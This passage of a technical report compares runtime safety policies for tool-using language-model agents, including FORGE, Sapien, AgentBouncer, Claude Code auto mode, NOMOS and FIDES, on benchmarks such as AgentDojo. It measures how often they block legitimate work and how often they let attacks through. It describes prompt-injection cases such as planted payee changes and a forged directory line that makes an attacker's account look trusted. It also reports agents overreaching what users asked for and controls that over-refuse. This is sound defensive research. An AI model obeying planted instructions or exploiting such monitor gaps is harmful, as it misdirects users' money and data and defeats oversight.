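Software has to infer the roles and origins, and it makes mistakes. On AgentDojo, with the three strongest models that Fan and colleagues tested, PACT blocked all the attacks, and the agents completed 38.1–46.4% of the benign tasks, compared with 46.4–59.8% without a defence. The researchers attribute the false blocks to errors in assigning roles. On 20 real MCP tools, the automatic method chose the right role 87.1% of the time. An argument named "query" is especially hard to classify because it may be harmless text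 in one tool and an executable command in another.

The roles matter, and checking arguments one by one is not enough. In one AgentDojo comparison, completion was 14.4% when every argument had to come from the user and 18.6% with roles. In the hand-built scenarios, removing the roles cut completion from 100% to 40%.

Roles help with the emailed summary more than with the invoice. The invoice's account number is a target and comes from an outsider's email, so a rule that requires targets to come from the user blocks the genuine payment.

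Sometimes an untrusted document should determine an argument, within limits. *APEX* (2026) describes an AgentDojo task in which a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent accordingly. The notice announces a €100 increase, and an attacker has added an instruction to change the recipient. The system lets the amount depend on the notice, provided that the €1,200 the agent proposes equals the old rent plus the increase. The recipient has to match the existing transaction. When the agent proposes the attacker's account, the system rejects only that argument, restores the old recipient and resubmits the payment. An attacker could still raise the rent by forging the increase, but the money would go to the landlord.

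### Exemptions for what the user asked for

A policy can also start with a strict rule and exempt actions that the user's request or a trusted record supports. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with FORGE, a monitor between the agent and its tools. FORGE keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with a link wherever one event may have influenced another. Each message from the model links back to everything in the history that the model received. Taint therefore spreads as widely as it does under a session rule, and the exemptions determine which calls can still go through.

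For a call that sends something out, the main rule is

Deny(a) if sends_out(a) ∧ tainted(a) ∧ destination(a, v) ∧ ¬anchored(v)

A destination v is anchored if it appears in the user's request, in a record the operator maintains or in another trusted source. If the user gives a colleague's address and asks for a note about a room booking, the agent can send the note even after reading untrusted documents. The project summary can go to the manager if the manager's address is in the request or the operator's records. This rule does not check the body of the message, so the summary could still contain something it shouldn't.

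A trusted destination does not show that the user wanted the action. FORGE therefore has further rules for consequential actions:

- The user's original request must ask for that kind of effect, such as a deletion or a cancellation. Text from a tool result cannot provide this consent.
- The particular target must come from the user or the operator's records. Other trusted sources are not enough here.
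- If the user describes the target instead of naming it, FORGE works out which item fits the description and compares it with the agent's choice.

The last rule covers a request to delete the largest file. The user hasn't named a file, and every name in the directory listing has the same origin, so origin alone can't identify the right one. FORGE takes the criterion from the request, finds the largest file in the listing and allows the deletion only if the agent chose that file. It also refuses if any listing in the agent's context has a different largest file. FORGE could therefore refuse a correct choice when the agent has listed two folders.

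Palumbo and colleagues compared these rules with the information-flow policy from Costa and colleagues. They ran both on AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent, without the planner from FIDES. In the configurations below, the software also repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Policy | Benign tasks completed | Attacks successful |
|---|---|---|
| No runtime policy | 83.7% | 14.1% |
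| Information-flow policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| FORGE's provenance rules | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The provenance rules recovered more than half of the work that the information-flow policy had stopped, and attackers succeeded at a similar rate. Counting only attacks that took effect, the rate was 0.3% under the information-flow policy and 0.2% under the provenance rules. Both results come from one standard set of attack prompts, so they don't show how well the rules would hold up against an attacker who studied them.

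FORGE still refused at least one call in 151 of the 485 benign runs, and the agent completed the task in 36 of those. A policy that allows only destinations found in the request or in trusted records will refuse a payment to an account printed only on an emailed invoice. The operator could prevent this by adding the supplier's account to its trusted records beforehand. Otherwise, the first payment fails, as it does under the payee rule.

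### Trusted values that the user did not ask for

An exemption for trusted sources can also be too broad. In three attacked runs without the repeated request, FORGE let the agent book a hotel that an attacker had chosen. The hotel was in a trusted catalogue and the dates matched the user's request, but the rules did not check the user's other criteria, a price limit and the best rating.

Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) study this problem in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. In their example, a user asks the agent to send a quarterly summary to "my manager", and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. A provenance rule accepts the wrong address because the directory is trusted. An old email thread or an outdated directory can produce the same mistake without an attacker.

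In 50 constructed cases, the wrong value came from trusted internal material. A check on the value's origin alone let all 50 wrong calls through. A check that required the value to appear word for word in the user's request stopped all 50 but also refused 16 of 50 legitimate tasks. Of the 16 refused requests, three referred to a person by description and 13 used a familiar name for a database or web service instead of its address.

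IntentFlow compares each important argument with a record of what the user authorised, and looks up phrases such as "my manager" in a directory. It blocked all 50 wrong calls and allowed all 50 legitimate tasks. These tests used a directory written by hand and supplied the correct record of the user's intent, which a deployed system would have to infer from the request. In a separate replay of tasks based on AgentDojo, IntentFlow refused five of 20 legitimate tasks because a name in its directory led to a different address from the one in the task.

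Service addresses were harder in another test of 30 legitimate requests. IntentFlow allowed only 14 (46.7%) when it refused every address it could not match. It allowed 28 (93.3%) when it asked the user about unresolved cases, though this assumes the user always answers correctly. A check on the user's intent therefore needs a good directory or a person to ask, because people seldom write requests in the form a strict comparison requires.

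### Data that changes after the agent reads it

Provenance rules don't check whether information is still current. An agent may read an invoice, wait an hour for approval and then pay it, although a colleague paid it during that hour. Databases have long prevented this kind of error by giving each record a version number and refusing a write if the number has changed since the read.

The trouble is that most changes to a record don't affect the pending action. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, give the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund for a defective item under a limit of £100:

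| Change before the refund | Is the refund still justified? |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Yes |
| The limit falls to £90 | Yes |
| The limit falls to £50 | No |
| Someone corrects the record to show no defect | No |
| Another worker issues the refund | No |

Each change produces a new version number. A version conflict means that something has changed, while a decision conflict means that the change has removed a reason for the action. The ATR system records the conditions behind each pending action and rechecks only those that a change affects.

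The evaluation of ATR used 210,000 trials based on 15 cases. A guard that made the agent replan after every change did so for all 84,000 harmless changes, while ATR did so for none of them. Neither system released an action that had become invalid. The developers wrote both the conditions and the correct outcomes, so the trials show that the method works when the conditions are right, but not how often developers would get them right.

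Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compare three guards on 16 infrastructure operations, including restarting a job, deleting a stored file and granting a role. For each operation they prepared harmful and harmless changes, and inserted them after the agent's read but before its write. They then checked what had actually changed in a PostgreSQL database. One operation promotes a data snapshot, meaning that it puts the snapshot into use:

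| Change before the promotion | Refuse after any change anywhere | Refuse if the record's version changed | Refuse if a safety condition is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| An audit field on the snapshot changes | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| Someone writes a note in a separate log | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |

Across 1,600 harmless changes, the guard that reacts to any change refused every action. The version guard refused 80%, and the guard with explicit safety conditions refused none. All three stopped every unsafe write their conditions were meant to cover. Without a guard, 45.5% of all writes in the test were unsafe.

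The 80% reflects the mix of changes that Zheng and colleagues chose, so it doesn't predict how often a version guard would refuse legitimate work elsewhere. In a second test, 16 other programs wrote to the database at random times while the agents paused for 0.3 seconds between reading and writing. As the share of harmless writes rose from 10% to 70%, the version guard's unnecessary refusals rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts. An agent can often reread the record and retry, but if the record changes often, another change may arrive before the agent finishes.

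The software that serves the read should also record the version number. In a replay of three models' proposals, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes when the guard relied on the number the model wrote into its proposal, because a model sometimes wrote a different number from the one it had seen. No decisions led to unsafe writes when the guard used the software's record instead.

Explicit conditions have a weakness similar to that of finer provenance rules, since somebody has to think of every condition that matters. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their conditions did not mention, such as an approval that expires after the agent reads it. The condition guard let all five through. The version guard stopped three because the change happened to alter the record's version. It missed the other two, including a new reference to a file the agent was about to delete, because that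 information was in a different table. A broad guard can therefore catch some problems nobody anticipated, but it also refuses many harmless actions.

Permissions can also change during a task. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, agents that reread the current permissions proposed the right action in all 120 cases where the new permissions allowed one. Adding a version check prevented wrong actions but let through only 83 of the 120 authorised ones.

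For the invoice task, an operator could let the agent pay only if the invoice is still unpaid and the supplier's account number has not changed. The agent could then still pay after an unrelated card payment changed the transaction history it had read, but not after a colleague had paid the same invoice.

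## Permissions written or judged by a model for each task

Most of the rules described so far are the same for every task, even though an assistant needs send_money to pay an invoice but not to summarise an inbox. An operator can use a model to tailor permissions to the task in two ways. A policy generator reads the user's request before the agent starts and writes the list of permitted calls. A judge reviews each call as the agent proposes it and decides whether it may run.

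Let u be the user's request, h the calls and results so far, and c the proposed call:

Generator: P = generate(u, tool descriptions), then allow c if P(c, h) is true

Judge: allow c if judge(u, h′, c) = yes

Here h′ is the part of the history that the judge sees. The generator writes the policy before the agent reads any untrusted content, so planted text cannot influence the policy, but the generator also hasn't seen the invoice. A judge can use what the agent has learned since then, although some of that material may come from an attacker.

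### What a list written in advance leaves out

For the invoice task, the simplest list contains three tools: read_inbox, get_transactions and send_money. It permits the genuine payment, but also a payment of any amount to any account. A tighter list would specify the payee's account, but the user only asked the agent to pay the supplier's invoice, so the generator doesn't have the account number.

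*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem with AgentDojo's rent task. The genuine rent increase and a planted request to redirect the user's Spotify payment use the same tool, so a list of tool names has to allow both or refuse both.

The list may also omit a tool that the agent turns out to need only once it has fetched a document. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a user who asked an agent to carry out an emailed to-do list. A model wrote a list of permitted tools from the request and left out send_email, because the user had not asked for any email and sending one could leak data. The to-do list called for a reply, so the task failed.

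Coding agents face a similar difficulty. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents and found 1,127 rules that software could check by watching the agent's actions and files. Only 26.4% of these rules included everything needed to enforce them. Another 64.2% needed details from the project (for instance, a rule might require running the full test suite without giving the command), and 9.4% needed details from the current task.

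### Rules about values the agent has yet to read

A generator that doesn't know the payee can still write a condition that the payee must meet. Sapien does this with a small policy language. In its notation, a policy for the invoice task might be:

read_inbox@mail . get_transactions@past . send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(paid_before), amount=PREDICATE(on_invoice))

The dots put the calls in order, and @mail and @past save their results. The names in brackets refer to short Python functions, which the generator also writes. paid_before checks that the account appears in the saved transactions, and on_invoice checks that the amount appears in the saved email. The agent cannot pay before reading both sources or invent an amount.

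Sapien turns the policy into a state machine. As the agent works, it tracks every state that fits the calls so far, along with the saved results. If none of those states permits a call, Sapien refuses it and sends the agent the failed check's name and code, so that the agent can try a permitted call.

The generator still has to choose which source may supply the payee. With paid_before, the policy refuses a new supplier's first invoice, as the fixed payee rule does. Unlike that rule, the generator can take the request into account, so a user who mentions a new supplier could get a different condition from one who asks for the usual monthly payment.

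For the to-do list, Sapien can start with a policy that permits only the call to fetch the list. Once the list arrives, the generator reads it and writes permissions for its items. In the emailed to-do task, this allowed send_email, but only to the person who had sent the list. An attacker who can edit the list can add items and so influence the permissions, which the design otherwise prevents. Tiffany and colleagues accept this because the user delegated the task to the list, and their security tests assume that an attacker who controls the list can make any call.

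In tests without attacks, agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents with no policy, depending on which of four models they used. Agents with generated lists of tool names completed up to two fewer. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks that use 32 applications, one model ran all 108 tasks, and its success rate with Sapien was within 4% of its rate without a policy. Across four models on a sample of 20 tasks, agents succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 of 80 without a policy.

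To test security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker fully controlled the agent, and checked whether the policy permitted any route to the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, Sapien ruled out 93–95% of attacks, while the tool lists ruled out 83–87%. The gap was wider on the full Toolathlon set (64.6% against 32.4%), where the attacks used tools that the task also needed. Most of the remaining attacks on both benchmarks worked through the content of a file or message, or through instructions the user had told the agent to follow.

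Many of Sapien's false blocks came from wrong guesses about data the generator had not seen. One policy required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the request, but the database had "London Luxury". Another blocked a rent update because the user had called the rent a standing order and the bank's records listed it as a one-time payment. Other policies omitted a tool the agent needed for reading. On AgentDojo, most refusals blocked the action that would have completed the task, and 11 of the 20 runs with a refusal failed.

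Users also have to wait for the policy. On AgentDojo, generation took 43–100 seconds per task on average, depending on the model.

### Prohibitions written from the task description

A generator can instead list what the agent must not do. In ActPlane's safety test, a model read only the description of each task and looked for files, commands and types of action that could cause harm, such as reading credentials or creating accounts. It then wrote rules that the operating system enforced, so they also covered scripts the agent started.

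Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested ActPlane on 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks from the OpenAgentSafety benchmark. Without a policy, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped the unsafe behaviour in 78 of those (74%). It also fired on 16% of the tasks in which the agent had behaved safely without it, because a harmless operation resembled a prohibited one.

The 16% figure suggests that a description alone only roughly predicts what the agent will need. It isn't a false-block rate for ordinary work, because the benchmark consists of tasks that call for something unsafe and includes little everyday work. The figure also counts how often a rule fired and doesn't show how many legitimate tasks failed as a result.

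In another test, Zheng, Wu and colleagues had a model translate 38 written project rules into ActPlane's language, then tried the translations on 76 recorded runs that obeyed the original rules. ActPlane wrongly intervened in 18 of these runs. In 17 of the 18, it enforced the rule as written, but the model had made that rule broader than the original.

### Permissions copied from a known solution

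If advance lists fail because the generator has to guess, a list written by someone who already knows how to do the task should work much better. Liu tested this on AgentDojo, separately from the MCP server experiment described earlier. Liu allowed every tool that only reads data, but allowed a write only if it matched one in the benchmark's reference solution for that task, including details such as the recipient or date. The access control list (ACL) and HCP both enforced these permissions.

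In the larger of two studies, three models each attempted 24 tasks without an attack. The table excludes sessions that reached a limit on turns or tool calls.

| Control | Sessions that completed the task |
|---|---|
| None | 68 of 69 (98.6%) |
| ACL | 60 of 68 (88.2%) |
| HCP | 59 of 67 (88.1%) |

Even permissions based on a correct solution therefore cost about ten percentage points. Liu then examined all 241 writes that the two controls had refused across both studies, and compared each with the reference solution:

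| Relation to the reference solution | Refused writes |
|---|---|
| Differs in substance | 219 |
| Uses a tool that the reference solution never calls | 15 |
| Unclear | 6 |
| Equivalent | 1 |

Trivial differences in format did not cause the refusals. Liu tried accepting alternative forms of dates and city names, and ignoring capitalization and stray spaces in names and addresses, but none of these changes would have allowed any of the 241 writes.

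More than one refusal may have been a mistake. Many tasks have several good solutions, so a write can differ in substance from the reference solution and still be what the user wanted. In the smaller study, the controls refused 40 calls that were not aimed at an attacker's goal. Fifteen of these differed from the reference in date or time, and eight in title. A meeting on the wrong day is probably an error, but a calendar entry with another sensible title may suit the user just as well. Liu also cautions that the categories don't identify what the user intended.

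The uncontrolled sessions support this reading. GLM-5.3-flash made six writes outside the reference permissions on tasks without an attack, and all 24 of its sessions still passed the benchmark's check. Those writes evidently didn't prevent a correct result, although some may have been unnecessary.

The 241 refusals are also a poor sample of ordinary work, because some came from sessions with planted attacks and the total counts every repeat of a refused call. In the larger study, 149 of the 191 refusals came from sessions with planted text, but no model attempted the attacker's goal, so the refusals prevented no attack. Refusals did show a benefit in the smaller study. When Liu replayed the recorded runs from both studies and allowed the first refused write in each run, four attacks succeeded, all from the smaller study.

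### Judging each call as it comes

A judge doesn't have to predict the whole task. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) applies one to coding agents and checks system calls, which are programs' requests to the operating system to open a file, start a process or connect to a network. A single tool call can trigger thousands of these. A tool that appears only to check a patch may also delete a password file, and the deletion appears as a system call even though it isn't in the agent's request.

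The judge is a language model. It receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for it and the system call in question. It then weighs whether the system call is necessary for the task and whether it is safe:

- It denies an unsafe call, however necessary the call seems.
- It allows a clearly safe call, even if the need for it is uncertain.
- In between, the less necessary a call seems, the surer the judge must be that it is safe.

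When a model decides permissions for each task, it can allow a call in one task and block the same call in another. Adding a line to the user's shell configuration file is reasonable if the user wants a directory added to the search path, but suspicious if the user only wants a README updated.

Asking a model about every system call would be far too slow, so AgentBouncer has 60 fixed rules that allow routine operations, such as loading standard libraries, and it reuses the model's earlier decisions within a task. On average, a task involved 28,167 decisions, and the model made only 7.8 of them. The system still increased the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds.

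Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer on software repair tasks without attacks. They compared it with AgentSpec, which uses fixed, handwritten rules, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier they used to judge each tool call. They also ran AgentBouncer without its judge, so that it refused everything its 60 rules didn't allow.

| Control | Tasks solved | Benign tool calls with a denial | Benign tool calls that failed because of the control |
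|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.47% | None | None |
| AgentBouncer | 72.94% | 3.42% | 0.25% |
| AgentBouncer without the judge | 8.24% | 45.71% | 13.91% |
| AgentSpec | 63.53% | 25.87% | 25.87% |
| Llama Guard on each tool call | 1.18% | 71.57% | 71.57% |

AgentBouncer's success rate is slightly higher, but by too little to count as an improvement. Still, the judge clearly did not prevent the agent from working. The fixed rules alone stopped every attack in the tests, but they also stopped the agent from saving its changes. Adding the judge restored the legitimate work but let 10.59% of attacks succeed, compared with 99.41% without any control. Llama Guard's result shows that using a model as the judge is not enough, since a badly suited one can block nearly everything.

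Most of AgentBouncer's wrong denials did no harm because they affected one system call within a larger operation. For example, a program that lists files may try to open the system's user list to find the owners' names. If AgentBouncer denies this, the program prints the owners' ID numbers instead and carries on.

The 0.25% failure rate is therefore unlikely to carry over to payments, where a refused transfer has no such fallback. The judge would also have difficulty with the invoice task because AgentBouncer withholds tool results to protect it from planted text. AgentBouncer can show it the contents of a web request, including an account number, so the judge could confirm that the user wanted an invoice paid, but not that the account number matched the invoice.

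### How much the judge should see

Claude Code's auto mode withholds the same information from the model that approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Text planted in a file therefore can't reach it directly, and the agent can't argue for an action's approval. A separate filter scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

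Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. The judge runs a quick, deliberately cautious check, then a slower check of whatever the first one flagged.

| | Benign calls blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data theft attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
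| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check removed most of the false blocks but also let through more of the dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it.

At a false-block rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 50 such calls would have about an 18% chance of at least one false block if the errors were independent. The rate was measured on software engineers' calls, so it could differ for an assistant that handles email and payments.

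Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans without giving a newer false-block rate. Its announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a denial. This figure combines correct and mistaken denials, so it can't show how much legitimate work the judge stopped, though Anthropic presents it as evidence that the judge works without slowing legitimate tasks.

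Withholding tool results from the judge causes a problem when an agent has to look something up before acting on it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent looks up the running jobs and tries to cancel the one with the closest name. The judge blocks this because the user never named that job and it might belong to someone else. Anthropic acknowledges that the judge can't distinguish a job identifier the agent found in a query result from one it made up. The same problem arises with an account number read from an invoice, since the user didn't mention it. The block is sensible if the agent guessed, but it is a false block if the lookup identified the right job or payee.

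Showing the judge less can make it too strict. Anthropic also tried a version that saw only the tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions of the versions tested but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the judge more evidence instead. Their system, Caper, runs a coding agent's command in an isolated copy of its workspace before deciding whether to keep the result. Suppose the agent tries to remove old build files and recompile. The same command may delete only those files in one project but the source code in another, depending on a script it runs. The judge receives a short report of what changed, which protected files the command read and which connections it attempted. If the judge refuses, the system restores the earlier state.

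To test this, Wu and colleagues prepared 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file, and 102 safe versions with the same request and command. Caper blocked 1.0% of the safe versions and let harm occur in 7.8% of the dangerous ones. The six existing systems they compared it with each allowed harm in at least 35.3% of the dangerous versions. Judges that saw only text tended to block both the safe and the dangerous versions. Asking a model to predict a command's effects reduced the harm but not the false blocks, while observing the effects reduced both.

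A model's decisions aren't fully repeatable, even when it has more evidence. Sharma and colleagues tested five defences, including auto mode, on calls that a task needed and calls it didn't. The defences allowed different amounts of unnecessary access depending on which model made the decisions, and the amounts also changed when the same questions were repeated. A judge may therefore permit a workflow in testing and refuse it later.

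Caper also depends on being able to undo the trial. Restoring a workspace reverses changes to local files, but it can't recall an email or refund a payment. Wu and colleagues therefore disable outbound network access in the sandbox, so the judge's only evidence of a network action is that the command tried to connect.

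## Telling a design limit from a bad setting

When a policy wrongly refuses a payment, the operator can change the policy's settings or replace it with a different kind of policy. Changing the settings is easier, but sometimes no setting helps. The test below, devised for this report, shows whether one would by comparing the refused step with an attack that the policy has to stop.

### The test

A policy decides on a few features of the history and the pending call, and ignores the rest. A basic session rule uses only two: whether the agent has read untrusted data, and which tool it is about to call. Let f(h, c) be the features that the policy takes from history h and call c, and let θ be its settings, such as its thresholds and its list of restricted tools. The decision is then

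decision = g(θ, f(h, c))

Suppose (h₁, c₁) is a legitimate step and (h₂, c₂) is an attack. If

f(h₁, c₁) = f(h₂, c₂)

the policy reaches the same decision on both, whatever θ is. The operator can only allow both or block both, so a policy that stops the attack also stops the legitimate step. This is a mechanism failure. If the features differ and another setting allows the legitimate step while still blocking the attack, the false block is a tuning failure.

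(A model that judges calls may answer the same question differently on two occasions. But if its input is identical for both steps, it is equally likely to approve either one.)

Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, proved a related result for ordinary software, about monitors that record which events have happened but not their order. Suppose a policy permits the sequences a, b, c, d and b, a, d, c, but not a, b, d, c. The monitor's record is the same after a and b in either order, so if it lets both permitted sequences finish, it must also let the forbidden one finish. An agent policy with this kind of record couldn't require a manager to approve the final version of an email, because "edit, approve, send" and "approve, edit, send" leave the same record by the time the agent calls send.

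Such a monitor can still be useful. Fong shows that it can enforce the Chinese Wall rule, which stops a consultant who has seen one company's data from opening a competitor's. Using few features is a problem only if a legitimate step and an attack share all of them.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses the same reasoning to count attacks. Its system turns a written policy into fixed rules for tool calls. Two attacks with the same features get the same decision, so one rule can stop both, however the attackers word them. Seven of AgentDojo's nine banking attack goals depend on who receives the money, and three rules covered the calls that serve the attacker's goal in all nine. But a legitimate payment with the same features as an attack also gets the same decision.

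### The invoice task under three rules

The table applies the test to the rules from earlier sections. In each case the agent has read the inbox and looked up past transactions, and is about to call send_money.

| Rule | What it checks | Invoice from a known supplier | Planted request to pay the attacker | First invoice from a new supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session rule | Has the agent read untrusted data? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
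| Action-type rule | Is this a payment without approval? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Payee-provenance rule | Is the account in the past transactions? | Yes | No | No |

Under the session rule and the action-type rule, both genuine invoices have the same features as the attack, so refusing them is a mechanism failure. Under the action-type rule, a person could approve the genuine payments and reject the attack, but only if someone is available to do so. The payee-provenance rule can distinguish the known supplier from the attacker, but it fails on the new supplier, whose invoice has the same features as the attack under that rule too.

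In a comparison by Yu and colleagues, one AgentDojo task asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The request doesn't give the account number, so the agent has to get it from the file, where an attacker can plant another one. Progent, a system that writes a policy from each request, could not set the payee in advance and let three attacks through on this task. The payee rule in NOMOS blocked every attempt to pay the attacker, but it also blocked payment of the genuine bill.

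### The verdict depends on the attack

Whether a mechanism fails depends on the attack. The payee rule works against an attacker who wants money sent to a new account, but not against a planted instruction to pay someone the user has paid before.

This happened in the NOMOS tests, where one attack tells the agent to make a transfer that mentions the account number of the user's recent dinner companion. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent made an unwanted payment to someone in the transaction history, usually the companion, and the rules allowed it. With a different model, the agent made such payments in 11 of 140 runs, totaling $41,250. If the operator has to stop these payments as well, the payee rule no longer separates the known supplier's invoice from an attack. Yu and colleagues suggest a condition that ties each payment to a request for that payment, which would give the policy another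 feature to check.

The verdict can also change in the other direction. Suppose an operator adopted a session rule only to stop agents from emailing secrets to outsiders, but send_money is on its list of restricted tools. Taking send_money off the list allows the invoice payment and still blocks the emails. Against that attack, the refused invoice is a tuning failure. (This assumes that the agent can't leak the secret in a payment reference.)

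Attackers may also be able to change the features. Kekatos and colleagues tested this by adding one line, formatted like a directory entry, to the text the agent had read. The line named the attacker's account or email address. It made the recipient count as known in 94% of the banking runs the payee rule had flagged and 99% of the office runs the recipient rule had flagged. When they changed the rules to trust a value only if it came back from a lookup the agent had made, none of the planted lines worked. The changed rules flagged exactly as many attacks and benign runs as before, so a test without an attacker would have found no difference between the two versions.

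### Rules that cannot express the difference

In some cases the features differ, but the rule language can't use the difference. Kekatos and colleagues give the example of a rule that allows a data export only if the user consented within the past 24 hours. It allows an export 12 hours after consent and refuses one 48 hours after. A language that can only require consent at some earlier time would treat the two exports alike, even though the log records the times. DejaVu, one of the monitoring tools in their study, has this limit unless it is extended.

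NOMOS has a similar limit. An airline's policy in its tests forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets customers upgrade the cabin if they keep the same flights. The agent uses the same tool for both. Each NOMOS rule uses one condition from a fixed list, and the compiled rule used "the cabin is basic economy", so it blocked permitted upgrades. A rule that the researchers had written by hand would also block them. The software had the reservation and the proposed changes, which were enough to tell an upgrade from a change of flight, but the rule needed a condition that covered both the ticket type and the change of flight.

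Another gap appears when data passes through many steps. Without recursive rules, a developer might have to write a separate rule for each possible number of steps. Palumbo and colleagues use a language that allows recursive rules, so one rule can track influence through any number of agents and tools.

These are still mechanism failures for the operator, because no available setting fixes them. But a developer can fix them by extending the rule language, without collecting more data.

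### A ceiling that a better model cannot raise

The test so far concerns one step, but some designs rule out whole tasks. Costa and colleagues give definitions that make this precise. They describe a task as

t = (q, T, D)

where q is the user's request, T the available tools and D the set of possible starting states of the data. For a starting state d, ⟦t⟧(d) is the set of action sequences that solve the task. Leaving out queries to the model, a task is data independent if

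⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

A task is data independent if at least one sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the data contains. The sequence may use a result whose content is unknown, for example by sending on whatever read_emails returns. If no single sequence works for all the data, the task is data dependent. For example, an agent asked to carry out a to-do list has to read the list before it can choose its tools.

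The second definition concerns the planner, the part of the agent that decides on the next action. A planner P realizes a task with model M if

run(P, M, d) ∈ ⟦t⟧(d) for every d in D

Here run(P, M, d) is the sequence of actions the agent takes. It has to solve the task for every possible state of the data, so one successful run is not enough.

FIDES can handle untrusted text without showing it to the planning model, either by passing it along unread or by having a separate model extract information from it, so with a perfect model it should complete every data-independent task. In a data-dependent task, the planning model usually has to read untrusted text before it can choose an action, and the policy then blocks most consequential actions. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by hand. In the table, the ceiling is the sum of the first two columns, and the last two columns give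 the results with policy checks on and no attack.

| Tasks | Data independent, no text to interpret | Data independent, separate model interprets text | Data dependent | Ceiling | FIDES with GPT-4o | FIDES with o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% | 95.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 90.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% | 56.2% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
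| Slack messaging | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 47.6% | 54.3% |

In banking, FIDES with o1 reached the ceiling, so a better model would probably gain little unless the policy or the planner's design also changed. In office work it was 30 points below the ceiling, and the model could do much better under the same policy.

The ceiling is only approximate because an agent can complete a data-dependent task by luck. In one banking task, the agent must change the password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions, but the model saw a large transaction amount, treated it as suspicious and changed the password. The change was correct, and the policy allowed it because the model had read nothing untrusted.

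Guessing had a larger effect on a simpler planner that could pass hidden text along but never read it. This planner shouldn't be able to complete any of the travel tasks, yet with GPT-4o it completed 44% of them with policy checks on. It sometimes recommended a highly rated hotel without having seen any ratings. In a banking task, it had to find the price of a New Year's gift and picked the only transaction dated 1 January. With other data, the same guesses could have been wrong. A benchmark that tests only one state of the data can therefore overstate which workflows a design reliably supports.

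### What a change of settings can achieve

Many policies depend on how the operator sorts tools into types. Kekatos and colleagues ran their five action-type rules unchanged with four different sortings. They had also labelled 54 tools by hand to check the original keyword sorting.

| How the tools were sorted | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| By keyword | 70.1% | 29.3% |
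| By keyword, with the hand labels where available | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| By keyword, plus any types that the hand labels added | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| By keyword, but ignoring tools that matched several types | 69.0% | 26.0% |

The share of benign runs flagged ranged from 26.0% to 43.9% depending on the settings. But the more accurate sorting flagged more legitimate work, because it identified risky tools that the keywords had missed and that legitimate users also needed. If changing the settings lowers the false-alarm rate, that alone doesn't show the old settings were wrong, since the policy may just have become laxer.

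An earlier correction is better evidence. The rules treated get_most_recent_transactions as a payment because its name contains the keyword "transaction", although the tool only reads records. Excluding read-only tools cut the share of benign runs flagged from 32.5% to 29.3% and barely changed detection (from 70.2% to 70.1%), so the false alarms it removed came from a bad setting. Another keyword, "ack", was meant to recognise acknowledgements but also matched the end of "slack". The monitor therefore counted calls such as invite_user_to_slack as approvals, which hid later attacks. Correcting this raised detection in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

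NOMOS produced an even clearer tuning failure during development. A telecom company's policy told staff to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler instead banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when staff should send them. On recorded runs that had completed their tasks, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The fix was to remove the rule from payment requests but keep it for a tool that restores a phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls. Deleting the whole rule would have removed that protection.

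In *SafeFlow*, Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026) varied the number of labels in a policy for groups of cooperating agents. SafeFlow labels sensitive sources and risky actions, and carries the labels through as agents delegate work and pass messages. It holds back irreversible actions until it has checked the whole workflow. The standard version has seven labels, including ones for access to credentials, sending data out and running code. The larger versions add labels for risks such as combining harmless facts about a person, moving money and changing access rights.

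| Configuration | Benign tasks completed | False positives | Attacks successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 labels | 88.7% | 5.4% | 22.1% |
| 7 labels | 90.6% | 5.9% | 12.7% |
| 10 labels | 91.2% | 6.1% | 10.4% |
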